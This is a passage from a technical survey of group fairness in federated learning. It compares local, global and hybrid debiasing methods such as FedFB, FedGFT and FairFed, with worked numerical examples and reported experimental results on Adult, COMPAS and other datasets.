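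When group shares differ between clients, FedAvg can also fall short of centralised fair training. The formal proof covers clients that each hold only one group. These clients have no local gap between groups to limit, so locally fair training reduces to ordinary training and leaves the same gap as an ordinary model. Centralised fair training can still reduce the gap to zero. For clients with a mixture of groups, Zeng and colleagues solved the optimisation problems for the ensemble, FedAvg and centralised training numerically. The ensemble had the largest minimum gap and centralised training the smallest, and the differences between the methods' accuracy-fairness curves grew as group shares differed more between clients.

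In the opening example with mixed clients, a model can meet both local limits exactly and still have a global gap of 0.36. A model that accepted everyone would have no gap of any kind, but training optimizes for accuracy within the local limits.

The proofs that put FedAvg ahead of the ensemble and behind centralised training compare only the smallest gap each approach can reach, not accuracy at a given gap. In simulations with three clients, the ensemble was sometimes more accurate than FedAvg. The theory also assumes that FedAvg finds the best solution to its problem. Zeng and colleagues justify this assumption only for well-behaved loss functions and enough rounds of training, and neural networks generally do not have such loss functions.

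### Results on actual datasets

Zeng and colleagues then trained small neural networks on one synthetic and three real datasets. They split Adult and COMPAS between two clients and the other two datasets among three, deliberately making the clients' data different. All three fair approaches used FairBatch, which adjusts how often each kind of record appears in training. The table gives the demographic parity gap, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over five runs. The gap compares each group with the whole population, as in the earlier FairBatch tests.

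| Method | Synthetic | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without debiasing | 0.406 (88.6%) | 0.153 (82.9%) | 0.167 (65.5%) | 0.026 (89.8%) |
| Ensemble of locally fair models | 0.248 (72.7%) | 0.034 (82.5%) | 0.088 (62.0%) | 0.014 (89.2%) |
| Locally fair training with FedAvg | 0.305 (82.3%) | 0.123 (80.1%) | 0.059 (59.5%) | 0.017 (89.3%) |
| Centralised fair training | 0.028 (72.6%) | 0.010 (81.4%) | 0.036 (61.6%) | 0.000 (88.3%) |

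On Adult, locally fair training with FedAvg reduced the gap from 0.153 to 0.123, only about a fifth of the way to the centralised result of 0.010. It was also less accurate than centralised training. Zeng and colleagues designed FedFB in response to this shortfall, and its clients also share group-level losses.

The Bank results provide little evidence about debiasing. The task is to predict whether a customer will accept a marketing offer, and about 88% of customers did not. A model that predicted "no" for everybody would therefore match the centralised result, with about 88% accuracy and no fairness gap.

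The ensemble had a smaller average gap than FedAvg on every dataset except COMPAS, the reverse of the order in the theorem. Part of this is noise. On the synthetic data, the standard deviations were 0.194 for the ensemble and 0.131 for FedAvg, much larger than the difference between the two averages, and on Bank the averages differ by only 0.003. The difference on Adult looks real because it also appeared with logistic regression, where the ensemble's gap was 0.032 and FedAvg's was 0.098, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.008.

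Adult probably does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies when ordinary training favours different groups at different clients, whereas models trained on Adult tend to favour the same group everywhere. In that case, according to Zeng and colleagues' analysis, an ensemble can match centralised training unless the required gap is very small. The theorem also assumes that every client has the same group proportions. The synthetic data violated this assumption, since one client received 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

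FedAvg may also have been far from the ideal solution that the theory assumes. Training lasted only 10 rounds, with 30 passes over the local data in each. With that many passes, each client's model can fit its own data closely before the server averages the parameters. Even if each client's model is fair, the averaged model may not be fair on any client's data or on the combined data.

Averaging models' predictions is safer than averaging their parameters. When predictions are averaged, the ensemble's gap in acceptance rates between groups cannot exceed the average of its members' gaps on the same population. Averaging parameters does not guarantee this. For example, if one model accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and another accepts 60% and 56%, averaging their predictions gives acceptance rates of 55% and 48%. The resulting gap of 7 percentage points is the average of the models'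 own gaps, 10 and 4. If the models favour different groups, their gaps partly cancel, and the ensemble's gap is smaller than the average.

### When fairness at each client is enough

Wang and colleagues show that local fairness does carry over to the global model when clients have similar group shares. For the demographic parity gap, let $R_k$ be the ratio of group A to group B at client $k$, and let $R$ be the ratio over all clients. If the global model's gap is at most $\alpha$ at every client, then

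$$\text{global gap} \le \alpha + \beta, \qquad \beta = \max_k \left|\frac{R_k}{R} - 1\right|$$

If all clients have the same mix of groups, $\beta$ is zero and the global gap can be no larger than the largest local one. If two clients of equal size instead have splits of 55:45 and 45:55, the overall ratio is 1 and the largest client ratio is 55/45 = 1.22, so $\beta$ is 0.22. This bound is loose, because the formula at the start of the section shows that a model with no local gaps could have a global gap of at most 0.10 here. With splits of 80:20 and 20:80, $\beta$ is 3, and the bound is uninformative because a gap cannot exceed 1.

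For the equal opportunity gap, the ratios count only people with a positive label. Two hospitals might each have equal numbers of male and female patients, and so have a $\beta$ of zero for demographic parity. But if most patients with the disease are men at one hospital and women at the other, a model could have equal true positive rates for men and women within each hospital and unequal rates overall.

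The bound does not cover the predictive parity gap, which compares groups among people who receive positive predictions. Clients cannot identify those people until the model exists, so they cannot calculate before training how much their data differ on this metric.

The theorem also assumes that the final global model is fair at every client. Locally fair training only encourages each client's model to be fair before the server averages the models, so clients would need to test the averaged model on their own data before relying on the bound.

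A separate result by Wang and colleagues concerns federations whose membership or client sizes may change. To have no global gap however the clients are weighted, a model must have the same acceptance rate for both groups and across all clients. In the opening example, both banks would have to accept, say, 50% of each group. Equal rates within each bank would not be enough if the rates differed between banks.

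In their experiments, differences between clients' data mattered less than the theory might suggest. They divided the Adult dataset among ten clients, with race as the sensitive attribute, and repeated each test 20 times. When the clients had nearly identical data, local reweighing cut the average global demographic parity gap from 0.047 to 0.029. When the clients had very different data, it cut the gap from 0.029 to 0.020, a slightly smaller proportional reduction, though these averages were much less precise.

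A sizeable gap remained even when clients had similar data, so heterogeneous data cannot be the only cause. Much of that gap probably remained because reweighing does not guarantee balanced predictions. FedGFT, a method from the same paper that uses statistics from all clients, kept the gap below 0.01 in both cases.

### How biased clients affect the rest

The clients discussed so far all try to reduce bias. Chang and Shokri studied ordinary training, in which none do, and found that clients with biased data can make the model less fair for the other clients. Their evidence comes mainly from the income-prediction task described earlier.

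To measure one client's effect on another, they recalculated each round's average without the first client's update, recorded how much the fairness gap changed on the second client's data, and added up these changes over all rounds. Clients whose separately trained models had large gaps tended to make the global model less fair for others, while clients with small gaps tended to make it fairer. The harm from the five most biased clients built up steadily throughout training.

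They traced much of this to the 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters that acted directly on the input for sex. Local training at biased clients made these parameters larger, and averaging passed part of the increase on to the global model. At the least biased client, local training made them smaller.

Chang and Shokri then changed only those 104 parameters in the finished model. Multiplying them by 0.1 lowered the equalized odds gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and cut accuracy to 67%. This is strong evidence that these parameters control the gap in this model.

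Leaving out one update in one round is weaker evidence about what would happen if a biased client left the federation, since later rounds would then also start from different models. The simple repair also requires sex to be one of the model's inputs. If developers remove it, bias can still enter through correlated features such as postcodes, and the relevant parameters may be much harder to find.

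The results suggest that locally fair training is vulnerable when only some clients use it. Clients that do not debias can keep pushing the global model toward unfairness, and the others can correct this only as far as it shows up in their own data. This would help explain why Ezzeldin and colleagues found that fairness deteriorated as fewer clients used reweighing. However, neither study tested this mechanism in a federation where only some clients debias.

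### Trade-offs between local and global fairness

Even when every client takes part, reducing the global gap can require larger local ones. Suppose that in the opening example client 1 must still accept 80 people and client 2 must still accept 20. To favor group B as much as possible, client 1 would accept all 20 of its applicants from group B and 60 of its 80 from group A. Client 2 would accept 20 of its 80 applicants from group B and nobody from group A. The overall acceptance rates would then be 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

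The global gap would fall from 0.36 to 0.20, but each client would have a local gap of 0.25. To remove the global gap altogether, the clients would have to change how many people they accept. If client 1's applicants are more likely to repay, that would make the model less accurate.

Hamman and Dutta use information theory to separate the kinds of unfairness involved. They measure global unfairness by the mutual information between the sensitive attribute $Z$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$, the quantity that the prejudice remover also penalises. For local unfairness, they use the same quantity when one already knows the client $S$. These two measures have one component in common:

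$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(Z;\hat{Y} \mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

Unique disparity is information about group membership that can be obtained from the prediction but not from the client's identity. For example, a model that approves men and rejects women at every bank has unique disparity, which contributes to both local and global unfairness.

Redundant disparity is information about a person's group that is available from the prediction and also from knowing the client. In the opening example, an accepted applicant is more likely to belong to group A only because accepted applicants mostly come from client 1, so all the unfairness is redundant. It amounts to about 0.10 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the prediction revealed a person's group completely.

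Masked disparity appears only when one looks at the prediction and the client together. It accounts for all the unfairness in the earlier example of two banks, one approving only men and the other only women.

Local debiasing can remove unique and masked disparity but has no direct effect on redundant disparity. A method that targets only the global gap can leave masked disparity in place. Hamman and Dutta also set up an optimisation problem to find the highest accuracy possible under chosen limits on both local and global unfairness. No federated method can exceed this accuracy under the same limits, data and clients.

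Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, calculate how much accuracy a federation must give up to limit both the local and global equalized odds gaps. Their motivating example is a hospital network that must be fair both across everyone it serves and within each hospital. They start from how often a model correctly identifies each class for each group at each client. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates, and the fairness limits restrict how much the rates can differ between groups. The achievable rates form a convex region, so a computer can search for the most accurate combination that meets all the limits. The full calculation becomes impractical with many classes, so they approximate the region with a simpler shape.

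*LoGoFair* (2025) and *FedFACT* (2025) also set separate targets for local and global fairness. *FedFACT* adds that training on a surrogate for the fairness metric makes the balance between accuracy and fairness hard to control, because the surrogate does not match the metric exactly.

### Letting clients use different models

Some researchers respond to these conflicts by giving up on a single shared model. In pFedFair, clients still learn from one another, but each ends up with a personalised model, because the best fair model for one client may be a poor one for another.

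Zeng and colleagues' analysis helps explain why. In their setting, the most accurate model that satisfies demographic parity uses a separate cutoff for each group, and moves the smaller group's cutoff further because doing so affects fewer people. At a client with 80% group A and 20% group B, group B's cutoff moves four times as far as group A's, and at a client with the opposite mix, the reverse is true. A shared model that can't use a person's client as an input has to compromise between these cutoffs, which reduces accuracy.

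As a compromise between one global model and a separate model for each client, the server can group clients with similar data and train one model per cluster. If the clients in a cluster also have similar group shares, Wang and colleagues' $\beta$ is small, and a model that is fair at every client will be nearly fair across the cluster. Clustering also gives small clients more data to learn from than they would have alone.

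Neither approach removes the gap in the opening example. Each bank could have its own model with no local gap, and the overall acceptance rates would still be 68% and 32%. Separate models may widen such gaps, since they give clients more freedom to accept people at different rates. Personalisation also doesn't help clients with only one group, because they still have no local gap to measure.

Whether local fairness is enough depends largely on who is responsible for the decisions. Hamman and Dutta point out that clients use the model on their own populations, so independent banks might reasonably each aim to be fair to their own applicants. But if both clients are branches of the same bank, the bank overall accepts 68% of one group and 32% of the other, and neither branch could discover this from its own records.

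## Client training guided by statistics from the server

The two branches could find their combined gap by each reporting a few totals to a server, and hybrid debiasing methods do this as part of training. Clients report summary statistics, the server uses them to calculate a correction for the whole federation, and each client applies that correction to its own data. These methods aim at global fairness and can work even when each client holds only one group.

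### Global reweighing

Suppose client 1 holds 100 people from group 0, of whom 20 have a positive label, and client 2 holds 100 people from group 1, of whom 60 do. Local reweighing would give every record a weight of 1. In the global version, which Abay and colleagues also proposed, the server applies the same formula to everyone's counts. Of the 200 people, 40% have a positive label and half belong to each group:

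| Group and label | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive | 20 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Group 0, negative | 80 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Group 1, positive | 60 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Group 1, negative | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

Both clients now train on data with a weighted positive rate of 40%, where the original rates were 20% and 60%.

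The exchange takes place once, before training. The server requests the counts, and each client adds random noise to its counts to protect individuals before sending them. The server then sends back the weights. Abay and colleagues report that this adds 1.5 rounds of communication. Training then runs as in FedAvg, except that it uses these weights.

Global reweighing was tested only on Adult data split evenly among eight clients. With light noise, the demographic parity gap between women and men was 0.05 and the equal opportunity gap was 0.01. Local reweighing also brought every measure into the acceptable range on this split, so the test gives no evidence about clients whose data come from a single group, where global reweighing should help most.

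The weights also go out of date when clients join or leave the federation. If a third client joins with 100 people from group 1, 20 of them positive, the correct weight for positive records in group 0 falls from 2.0 to 1.67, and the weight for positive records in group 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.83. With the old weights, group 0 would have a weighted positive rate of 40% and group 1 only 23%, so the correction would favour group 0. Abay and colleagues therefore consider global reweighing unsuitable for federations that clients join and leave during training.

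### FedFB: weights that respond to the model's errors

FedFB, by Zeng and colleagues, is a federated version of FairBatch. For demographic parity, it relies on the fact that a group's acceptance rate can be worked out from the model's errors. Let $L^-_a$ be the number of people in group $a$ whom the model wrongly accepts, divided by the size of the group, and let $L^+_a$ be the number it wrongly rejects, divided in the same way. If a share $p_a$ of the group has a positive label, the model accepts a share $p_a - L^+_a + L^-_a$. With two groups, the difference in acceptance rates is

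$$F = (p_1 - L^+_1 + L^-_1) - (p_0 - L^+_0 + L^-_0)$$

With the same two clients, suppose the current model wrongly rejects 5 people and wrongly accepts 10 at client 1. Group 0's acceptance rate is then 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25. At client 2, the model wrongly rejects 12 and wrongly accepts 7, so group 1's rate is 0.60 − 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.55. $F$ is therefore 0.30. Each client can compute the part of $F$ that comes from its own errors, and the server only needs the sum.

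The server uses $F$ to adjust one coefficient for each group, $\lambda_a$, and the clients then minimise a reweighted loss:

$$\sum_a \Big[\lambda_a L^-_a + \Big(\frac{2n_a}{n} - \lambda_a\Big) L^+_a\Big]$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of people in group $a$ and $n$ is the total. Each $\lambda_a$ starts at $n_a/n$, which weights wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections equally and reproduces the ordinary loss. Raising $\lambda_a$ gives more weight to wrongful acceptances in that group and less to wrongful rejections, which pushes the group's acceptance rate down.

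A round of FedFB has four steps:

1. The server sends out the global model and the current coefficients.
2. Each client trains on the reweighted loss.
3. Each client returns its model and its contribution to $F$, both under secure aggregation.
4. The server averages the models and updates the coefficients.

The update rule is

$$\lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a + \alpha\,\frac{\mu_a}{\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

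where $\alpha$ is the step size and, with two groups, $\mu_1 = F$ and $\mu_0 = -F$. Dividing by the length of $\mu$ means that only the sign of $F$ matters, and each coefficient moves by $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$. In the example, both coefficients start at 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda_1$ rises to 0.57 and $\lambda_0$ falls to 0.43. In group 0, wrongly rejecting someone now costs 1.33 times as much as wrongly accepting someone, and in group 1 the reverse is true.

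In training, a smooth loss replaces the error counts, so $F$ becomes a surrogate for the gap. The versions for equal opportunity and equalized odds compare the groups' losses directly, as FairBatch does.

Zeng and colleagues prove that with two groups the coefficients approach the values that minimise the squared gap in the surrogate. The proof requires the steps to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without bound. The loss must also be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and FedAvg must nearly finish training between coefficient updates. Meeting the last condition would make training extremely slow, so in practice they update the coefficients every round. They also train neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The guarantee, which they call partial, therefore does not strictly cover their experiments.

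FedFB nevertheless did well on two of the four datasets. On the synthetic data, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.406 under FedAvg to 0.051, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 72.5%. Most of that loss seems to result from enforcing parity on this dataset, because centralised fair training was hardly more accurate. On Adult, FedFB had a gap of 0.028 and an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with gaps of 0.153 under FedAvg and 0.123 under locally fair training. The ensemble of locally fair models had a similar average gap and was about two percentage points more accurate, but its gap varied much more between runs.

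The other two datasets provide less support. On COMPAS, FedFB's gap of 0.086 was larger than the 0.059 that locally fair training achieved. On Bank, FedFB had no gap and an accuracy of 88.3%, but a model that predicted "no" for everyone would match both results. The low gaps are also partly due to tuning, since Zeng and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ and kept the one that gave the fairest model.

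Differences between clients' data did not seem to hurt FedFB. When Zeng and colleagues split the synthetic data among clients in three increasingly uneven ways, the gaps were 0.058, 0.051 and 0.013. This makes sense because the server uses totals for the whole federation, which do not depend on which client holds each record.

### What the group losses reveal

Group losses reveal more than an ordinary model update does. A server with access to one hospital's figures could infer how often the model misses disease in that hospital's female patients. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this extra leakage and offer two protections.

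Secure aggregation works well in a large federation, but in a federation of two banks, a server that colluded with one bank could subtract that bank's contribution from the total and recover the other's.

The other is to round each loss to one of 1,024 levels, so that it takes only 10 bits to send. FedFB still performed well on the synthetic data with this restriction. But rounding is weak protection by itself. If the loss is an error rate between 0 and 1, the levels are about 0.001 apart. For a group of 300 people, one more error changes the rate by 0.003, so a server that had the group's size could still calculate the exact number of errors.

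### FedGFT: dividing the global gap among clients

FedFB changes the weights on different kinds of error. FedGFT, by Wang and colleagues, instead adds a fairness penalty to the loss, as the prejudice remover does, but the penalty depends on the global gap. To split that gap into parts that clients can compute, Wang and colleagues have each client divide its own accepted applicants by the global size of each group:

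$$G_k = \frac{\text{accepted from A at client } k}{\text{everyone in A}} - \frac{\text{accepted from B at client } k}{\text{everyone in B}}$$

The global demographic parity gap is the absolute value of the sum of these contributions. In the earlier example of two banks with 100 people from each group overall, bank 1 accepted 64 people from group A and 16 from group B, and bank 2 accepted 4 and 16. Their contributions are 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, which add up to the global gap of 0.36.

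The split works because group sizes do not depend on the model. It also works for the equal opportunity gap, but not for the predictive parity gap, whose denominators change with the model.

During a round, client $k$ minimises

$$L_k(\theta) + \lambda\, c\, \frac{G_k(\theta)}{w_k}$$

Here $L_k$ is the client's ordinary loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w_k$ is the client's share of all records, which cancels the weight the server gives the client when it averages. The server supplies $c$, which in the simplest version is 1 if the global model currently favours group A and −1 if it favours group B. With $c = 1$, both banks lower their penalty by accepting fewer people from group A or more from group B, even though bank 2's own contribution already favours group B.

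A push of constant strength can overshoot when the gap is small. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the square of the gap, which makes $c$ twice the signed gap. In the example, $c$ would start at 0.72 and fall to 0.10 once the gap reached 0.05. On COMPAS, the two versions gave similar final results, but training was much more stable with the squared penalty. Like the prejudice remover, both versions use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions.

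If every client takes a single gradient step per round, the averaged update is a correct step on the global objective. Wang and colleagues prove that in this case training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best solution. With several local steps, $c$ stays fixed while the client's model moves, and the proof no longer applies. On COMPAS, however, one, two or five passes over the local data gave similar results.

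The table adds two datasets and the equal opportunity gap to the earlier comparison on Adult, for clients whose data differed strongly. Wang and colleagues trained FedGFT separately for each metric. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person is smiling.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Metric | FedAvg | Local reweighing | FedGFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
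| Adult, race | Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Adult, race | Equal opportunity | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS, sex | Demographic parity | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| COMPAS, sex | Equal opportunity | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| CelebA, sex | Demographic parity | 0.147 | 0.137 | 0.081 |
| CelebA, sex | Equal opportunity | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

FedGFT had the smallest gap in five of the six comparisons. It lost no accuracy on Adult, but on CelebA its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%, and local reweighing did about as well on equal opportunity without losing accuracy. The COMPAS rows are weak evidence, because no method was more than about 57% accurate with such different clients, and a model that barely predicts anything can easily have small gaps. With more similar clients, accuracy on COMPAS was about 65%, and FedGFT still had much smaller gaps than local reweighing.

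Wang and colleagues also gave each client data from only one COMPAS group. FedGFT still produced small gaps, but it lost more accuracy. With a moderate penalty, the demographic parity gap was 0.028 and accuracy was 62.5%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the gap fell to 0.009, but accuracy fell to 53.0%, little better than random guessing. When clients held both groups, FedGFT had reached a gap of 0.004 with 65.0% accuracy.

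This is plausibly because a client whose applicants all belong to group A can reduce the gap only by lowering their scores. Without group B applicants for comparison, it cannot learn which features drive the difference, and may lower every applicant's score.

### Comparing whole distributions of predictions

FedGFT computes its penalty from predicted probabilities, so the penalty can be zero even when the resulting decisions favor one group. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5, and gives half of group B a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so the penalty is zero. But if the lender accepts scores above 0.6, it accepts nobody from group A and half of group B.

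Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025), in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, penalise differences between the groups' whole distributions of scores. They use the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The version in their experiments is, up to a constant factor,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|a-b| - \mathbb{E}|a-a'| - \mathbb{E}|b-b'|$$

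where $a$ and $a'$ are the scores of two people drawn at random from group A, and $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of two people from group B. The formula compares the typical distance between groups with the typical distances within them, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, the distance between groups is always 0.3. The distance within group A is 0 and the average distance within group B is 0.3, so the result is 0.6 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.3.

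Clients cannot compute this penalty separately and average the results. Rychener and colleagues prove that a distance measure cannot be split into local penalties in this way if it is zero only for identical distributions. Their proof uses a case like the earlier example of two banks that favour opposite groups, where the global penalty is zero but each local penalty is positive. The formula also depends on pairs of scores from people at different clients, and no single client can see both scores.

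Their solution is to let clients use each other's scores. At the start of each round, the server collects a sample of the current model's scores for each group from across the federation and sends both samples to the clients. During local training, each client compares its own people's scores with these fixed samples. The penalty pushes each group's scores towards values where the other group's scores are more common.

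For example, suppose the sampled scores are 0.2 and 0.4 for group A, and 0.6 and 0.8 for group B. A client that scores someone from group A at 0.5 can lower its penalty by raising that score to 0.6, which moves it closer to group B's scores and further from group A's. The client can do this even if its own data includes nobody from group B.

At the start of a round, the resulting gradient is correct on average. It becomes less accurate as the client's model moves away from the one that produced the samples, and the next round's samples correct the error. Rychener and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, with $E$ local steps per round and $S$ randomly chosen clients, the expected squared gradient is at most of order

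$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{EST}} + \frac{1}{E^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}$$

Over a long run, the middle term dominates, so halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. Ordinary FedAvg has a guarantee of the same order. Unlike the result for FedGFT, the result here allows several local steps per round. But it requires smooth functions, and both the absolute distances in the penalty and the neural networks used have kinks, so the proof does not strictly apply to the experiments.

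The first test of the method used artificial data for ten clients, built so that a perfectly accurate model would be fair globally but unfair at every client. Even a strong global penalty preserved accuracy, as centralised training did. A local version of the same penalty made the model much less accurate and did not reliably make it fairer. The test demonstrates the problem clearly, but the data were designed to defeat local methods.

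The experiments also used two real datasets. In one, the clients were US states, and the task was to predict which communities had more violent crime than the national average. The sensitive attribute was whether a community's share of Black residents was above the median. The global penalty did better than the local one. It did about as well as FairFed, and both came close to centralised training.

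The other dataset was COMPAS, split among three clients by defendants' age, with race as the sensitive attribute. The local penalty lost considerable accuracy once the fairness gap fell below 0.1, while the global penalty remained competitive with centralised training down to a gap of about 0.05. Stronger penalties made the model both less accurate and less fair, which Rychener and colleagues attribute to noise in the sampled scores. FedFB reached low gaps but lost accuracy, and changing its step size did not let users choose a different balance between fairness and accuracy.

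Samples of 50 scores per group were enough in the reported tests, but samples of 20 gave poor results. The server needs individual people's scores, so secure aggregation, which reveals only sums, cannot be used to hide them. Clients would have to add noise to the scores instead.

### Sharing generated data

*AFed* gives clients synthetic data that represent the whole federation, instead of the statistics used by the methods above. A generator, a neural network that produces artificial examples, learns what each group's data look like. Its output imitates the compressed features that the model extracts from a record, which contain less detail about individuals than the record itself. For each real person, the client generates features for someone in the other group and blends them with the real person's features in random proportions. Training penalizes the model if its prediction changes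 as the blend shifts from one group to the other.

AFed has two versions, AFed-G and AFed-GAN. In AFed-G, each client also trains a small classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the features, and the server trains the generator to produce features that all the clients' classifiers label correctly. In AFed-GAN, the clients train the generator themselves, together with a second network that is trained to distinguish generated features from real ones, and the server averages both networks. AFed-G requires less work from clients, but its generator tends to produce only easy, typical examples, because the classifiers provide little information about people far from the boundary between groups.

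In tests with five clients, AFed-G and AFed-GAN did about equally well on Adult, and AFed-GAN did better on three datasets of face photographs. Both were more accurate than FedAvg, perhaps because the generated data also gave clients information about people missing from their own data. In a further test on one of the face datasets, AFed-G brought little benefit when only 20% of clients took part in each round, while AFed-GAN's results barely changed.

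As described, AFed-G also needs each client's classifier separately, so it is incompatible with secure aggregation. *AFed* leaves combining fairness with formal privacy protection to future work.

### Missing clients, extra messages and new software

Hybrids depend on up-to-date figures from every client, and a missing client can reverse the sign of the measured gap. In the two-bank example, the contributions to the global gap were 0.48 from bank 1 and −0.12 from bank 2, so the model favours group A by 0.36. If bank 1 is offline and the server uses only bank 2's figure, the model will appear to favour group B by 0.12. The server's correction will then push bank 2 to accept more people from group A, which widens the real gap. The server could reuse bank 1's last report, but that describes an older model.

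FedFB has the same weakness, because the reported total determines which way its coefficients move. The convergence proofs for FedGFT and the maximum mean discrepancy penalty allow for absent clients only if the server chooses participants at random. That assumption fails when phones are usually offline or a hospital leaves halfway through training. In Rychener and colleagues' experiments, every client took part in every round.

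The methods also add messages to the usual exchange of models:

| Method | Clients send before training | Clients send in each round | Server sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reweighing | Noisy counts by group and label | Nothing extra | One weight per combination, once |
| FedFB | Group counts | Contribution to $F$ | New coefficients |
| FedGFT | Group counts | Contribution to the global gap | Direction of the gap, and its size if squared |
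| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | Group counts | A sample of scores | Samples for both groups |
| AFed-G | Nothing | Attribute classifier | Generator |
| AFed-GAN | Nothing | Generator and second network | Averaged versions of both |

Except for the networks in AFed, these messages are tiny compared with the model, so delay may be a bigger problem than message size. For the maximum mean discrepancy penalty, clients have to receive the new global model, run it on their data and return scores before the round's training can begin. When clients are phones with unreliable connections, each additional exchange makes it more likely that one will drop out.

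Every client also needs new software. The change can be small, and Wang and colleagues describe FedGFT as a one-line addition to the local training step. But some clients may still run plain FedAvg. Under local reweighing, such a client only fails to debias its own update. In a hybrid, the people in its data are also missing from the totals that guide the other clients. If older phones lack the update and their owners mostly belong to one group, the server will misjudge the gap between groups in every round.

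## Changing how much each client counts at the server

FedAvg weights each client by its number of samples, regardless of how the model treats different groups. FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, adjusts these weights in every round. Each client debiases its own training with a local method such as reweighing, and the server then gives its update more or less weight depending on how the global model performs on that client's data.

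### One round of FairFed

To set the weights, clients first need the global fairness gap. As in FedGFT, this gap splits into one contribution per client. For the equal opportunity gap, let $N_a$ be the number of people in group $a$ with a positive label across all clients, and let $T_{a,k}$ be the number of them at client $k$ whom the model correctly accepts. The global gap is

$$F = \sum_k \left(\frac{T_{0,k}}{N_0} - \frac{T_{1,k}}{N_1}\right)$$

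Group 0 is the disadvantaged group, so a negative gap means it does worse. Before training, the clients use secure aggregation to add up $N_0$ and $N_1$ once. In every round, they test the current global model on their own data and add up their contributions the same way.

Each client also works out its local gap $F_k$ and how far this is from the global gap, $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$. Another secure sum gives the average distance $\bar{\Delta}$, and the client updates its weight:

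$$\omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})$$

Each client's weight starts at the FedAvg value, $n_k/n$, then rises if the client's distance is below average and falls if it is above average. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the weights can change, and $\beta = 0$ gives FedAvg. After local training, each client multiplies its model by its weight. The server adds up the results under secure aggregation and divides by the total weight.

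Suppose three banks of equal size train a loan model with $\beta = 1$, and each has 100 creditworthy applicants:

| Bank | Creditworthy women approved | Creditworthy men approved | Local gap | Contribution to global gap | Distance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 of 50 | 40 of 50 | −0.16 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 39 of 50 | 40 of 50 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 20 of 40 | 48 of 60 | −0.30 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

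Overall, the model approves 91 of 140 creditworthy women (65%) and 128 of 160 creditworthy men (80%), so the global gap is −0.15. The average distance is 0.097. Bank 1's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.333 − (0.01 − 0.097) = 0.42, and the other two banks lose weight.

The changes add up over rounds. If the gaps stayed the same, bank 3 would lose 0.053 every round and its weight would be negative by the seventh. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, point out that the standard implementation sets negative weights to zero, which can remove a client's data from the model. Small clients are most at risk because they start with little weight. In a federation of US states that Ezzeldin and colleagues tested, Wyoming held 3,064 of about 1.66 million records, so its starting weight was about 0.002. With $\beta = 1$, a distance only 0.002 above the average would remove all of that weight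 in one round.

An earlier version of FairFed multiplied each client's FedAvg weight by $e^{-\beta\Delta_k}$ and rescaled the results to sum to 1. These weights are always positive and do not build up over time. In the example, they would be 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Wang and colleagues used this exponential rule when they compared FairFed with FedGFT, and measured each client's gap on its newly trained model instead of the global model. Two papers that report results for "FairFed" may therefore have tested different algorithms.

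### Why a nearly fair client loses weight

FairFed gives more weight to clients whose local gap is close to the global one, whether that gap is large or small. Bank 2 therefore loses weight even though it has almost no gap, and it ends up with only slightly more weight than bank 3, which has the largest gap.

The reason for this seemingly perverse choice is that the local gap describes the global model on a client's data. Bank 2's small gap means that the current model happens to treat its applicants almost equally, not that bank 2 trains fairer models, so its data provide little information about the problem the federation needs to fix. At bank 1, the model is about as unfair as it is overall, so a local correction there is more likely to suit all clients. Ezzeldin and colleagues rely on debiasing at such typical clients to steer the global model.

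The weights do not correct bias on their own. If the model had a gap of −0.30 at every bank and overall, every distance would be zero and the weights would not change. Bank 1's extra weight would also help little if bank 1 trained without debiasing.

The experiments support this reading. FairFed beat plain FedAvg with local reweighing at every client only once about 40% of FairFed's own clients reweighed their data. Its advantage also depended on the local method. When clients in the Adult experiment had nearly identical data, FairFed with fair linear representations did no better than plain FedAvg.

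### Results on Adult and COMPAS

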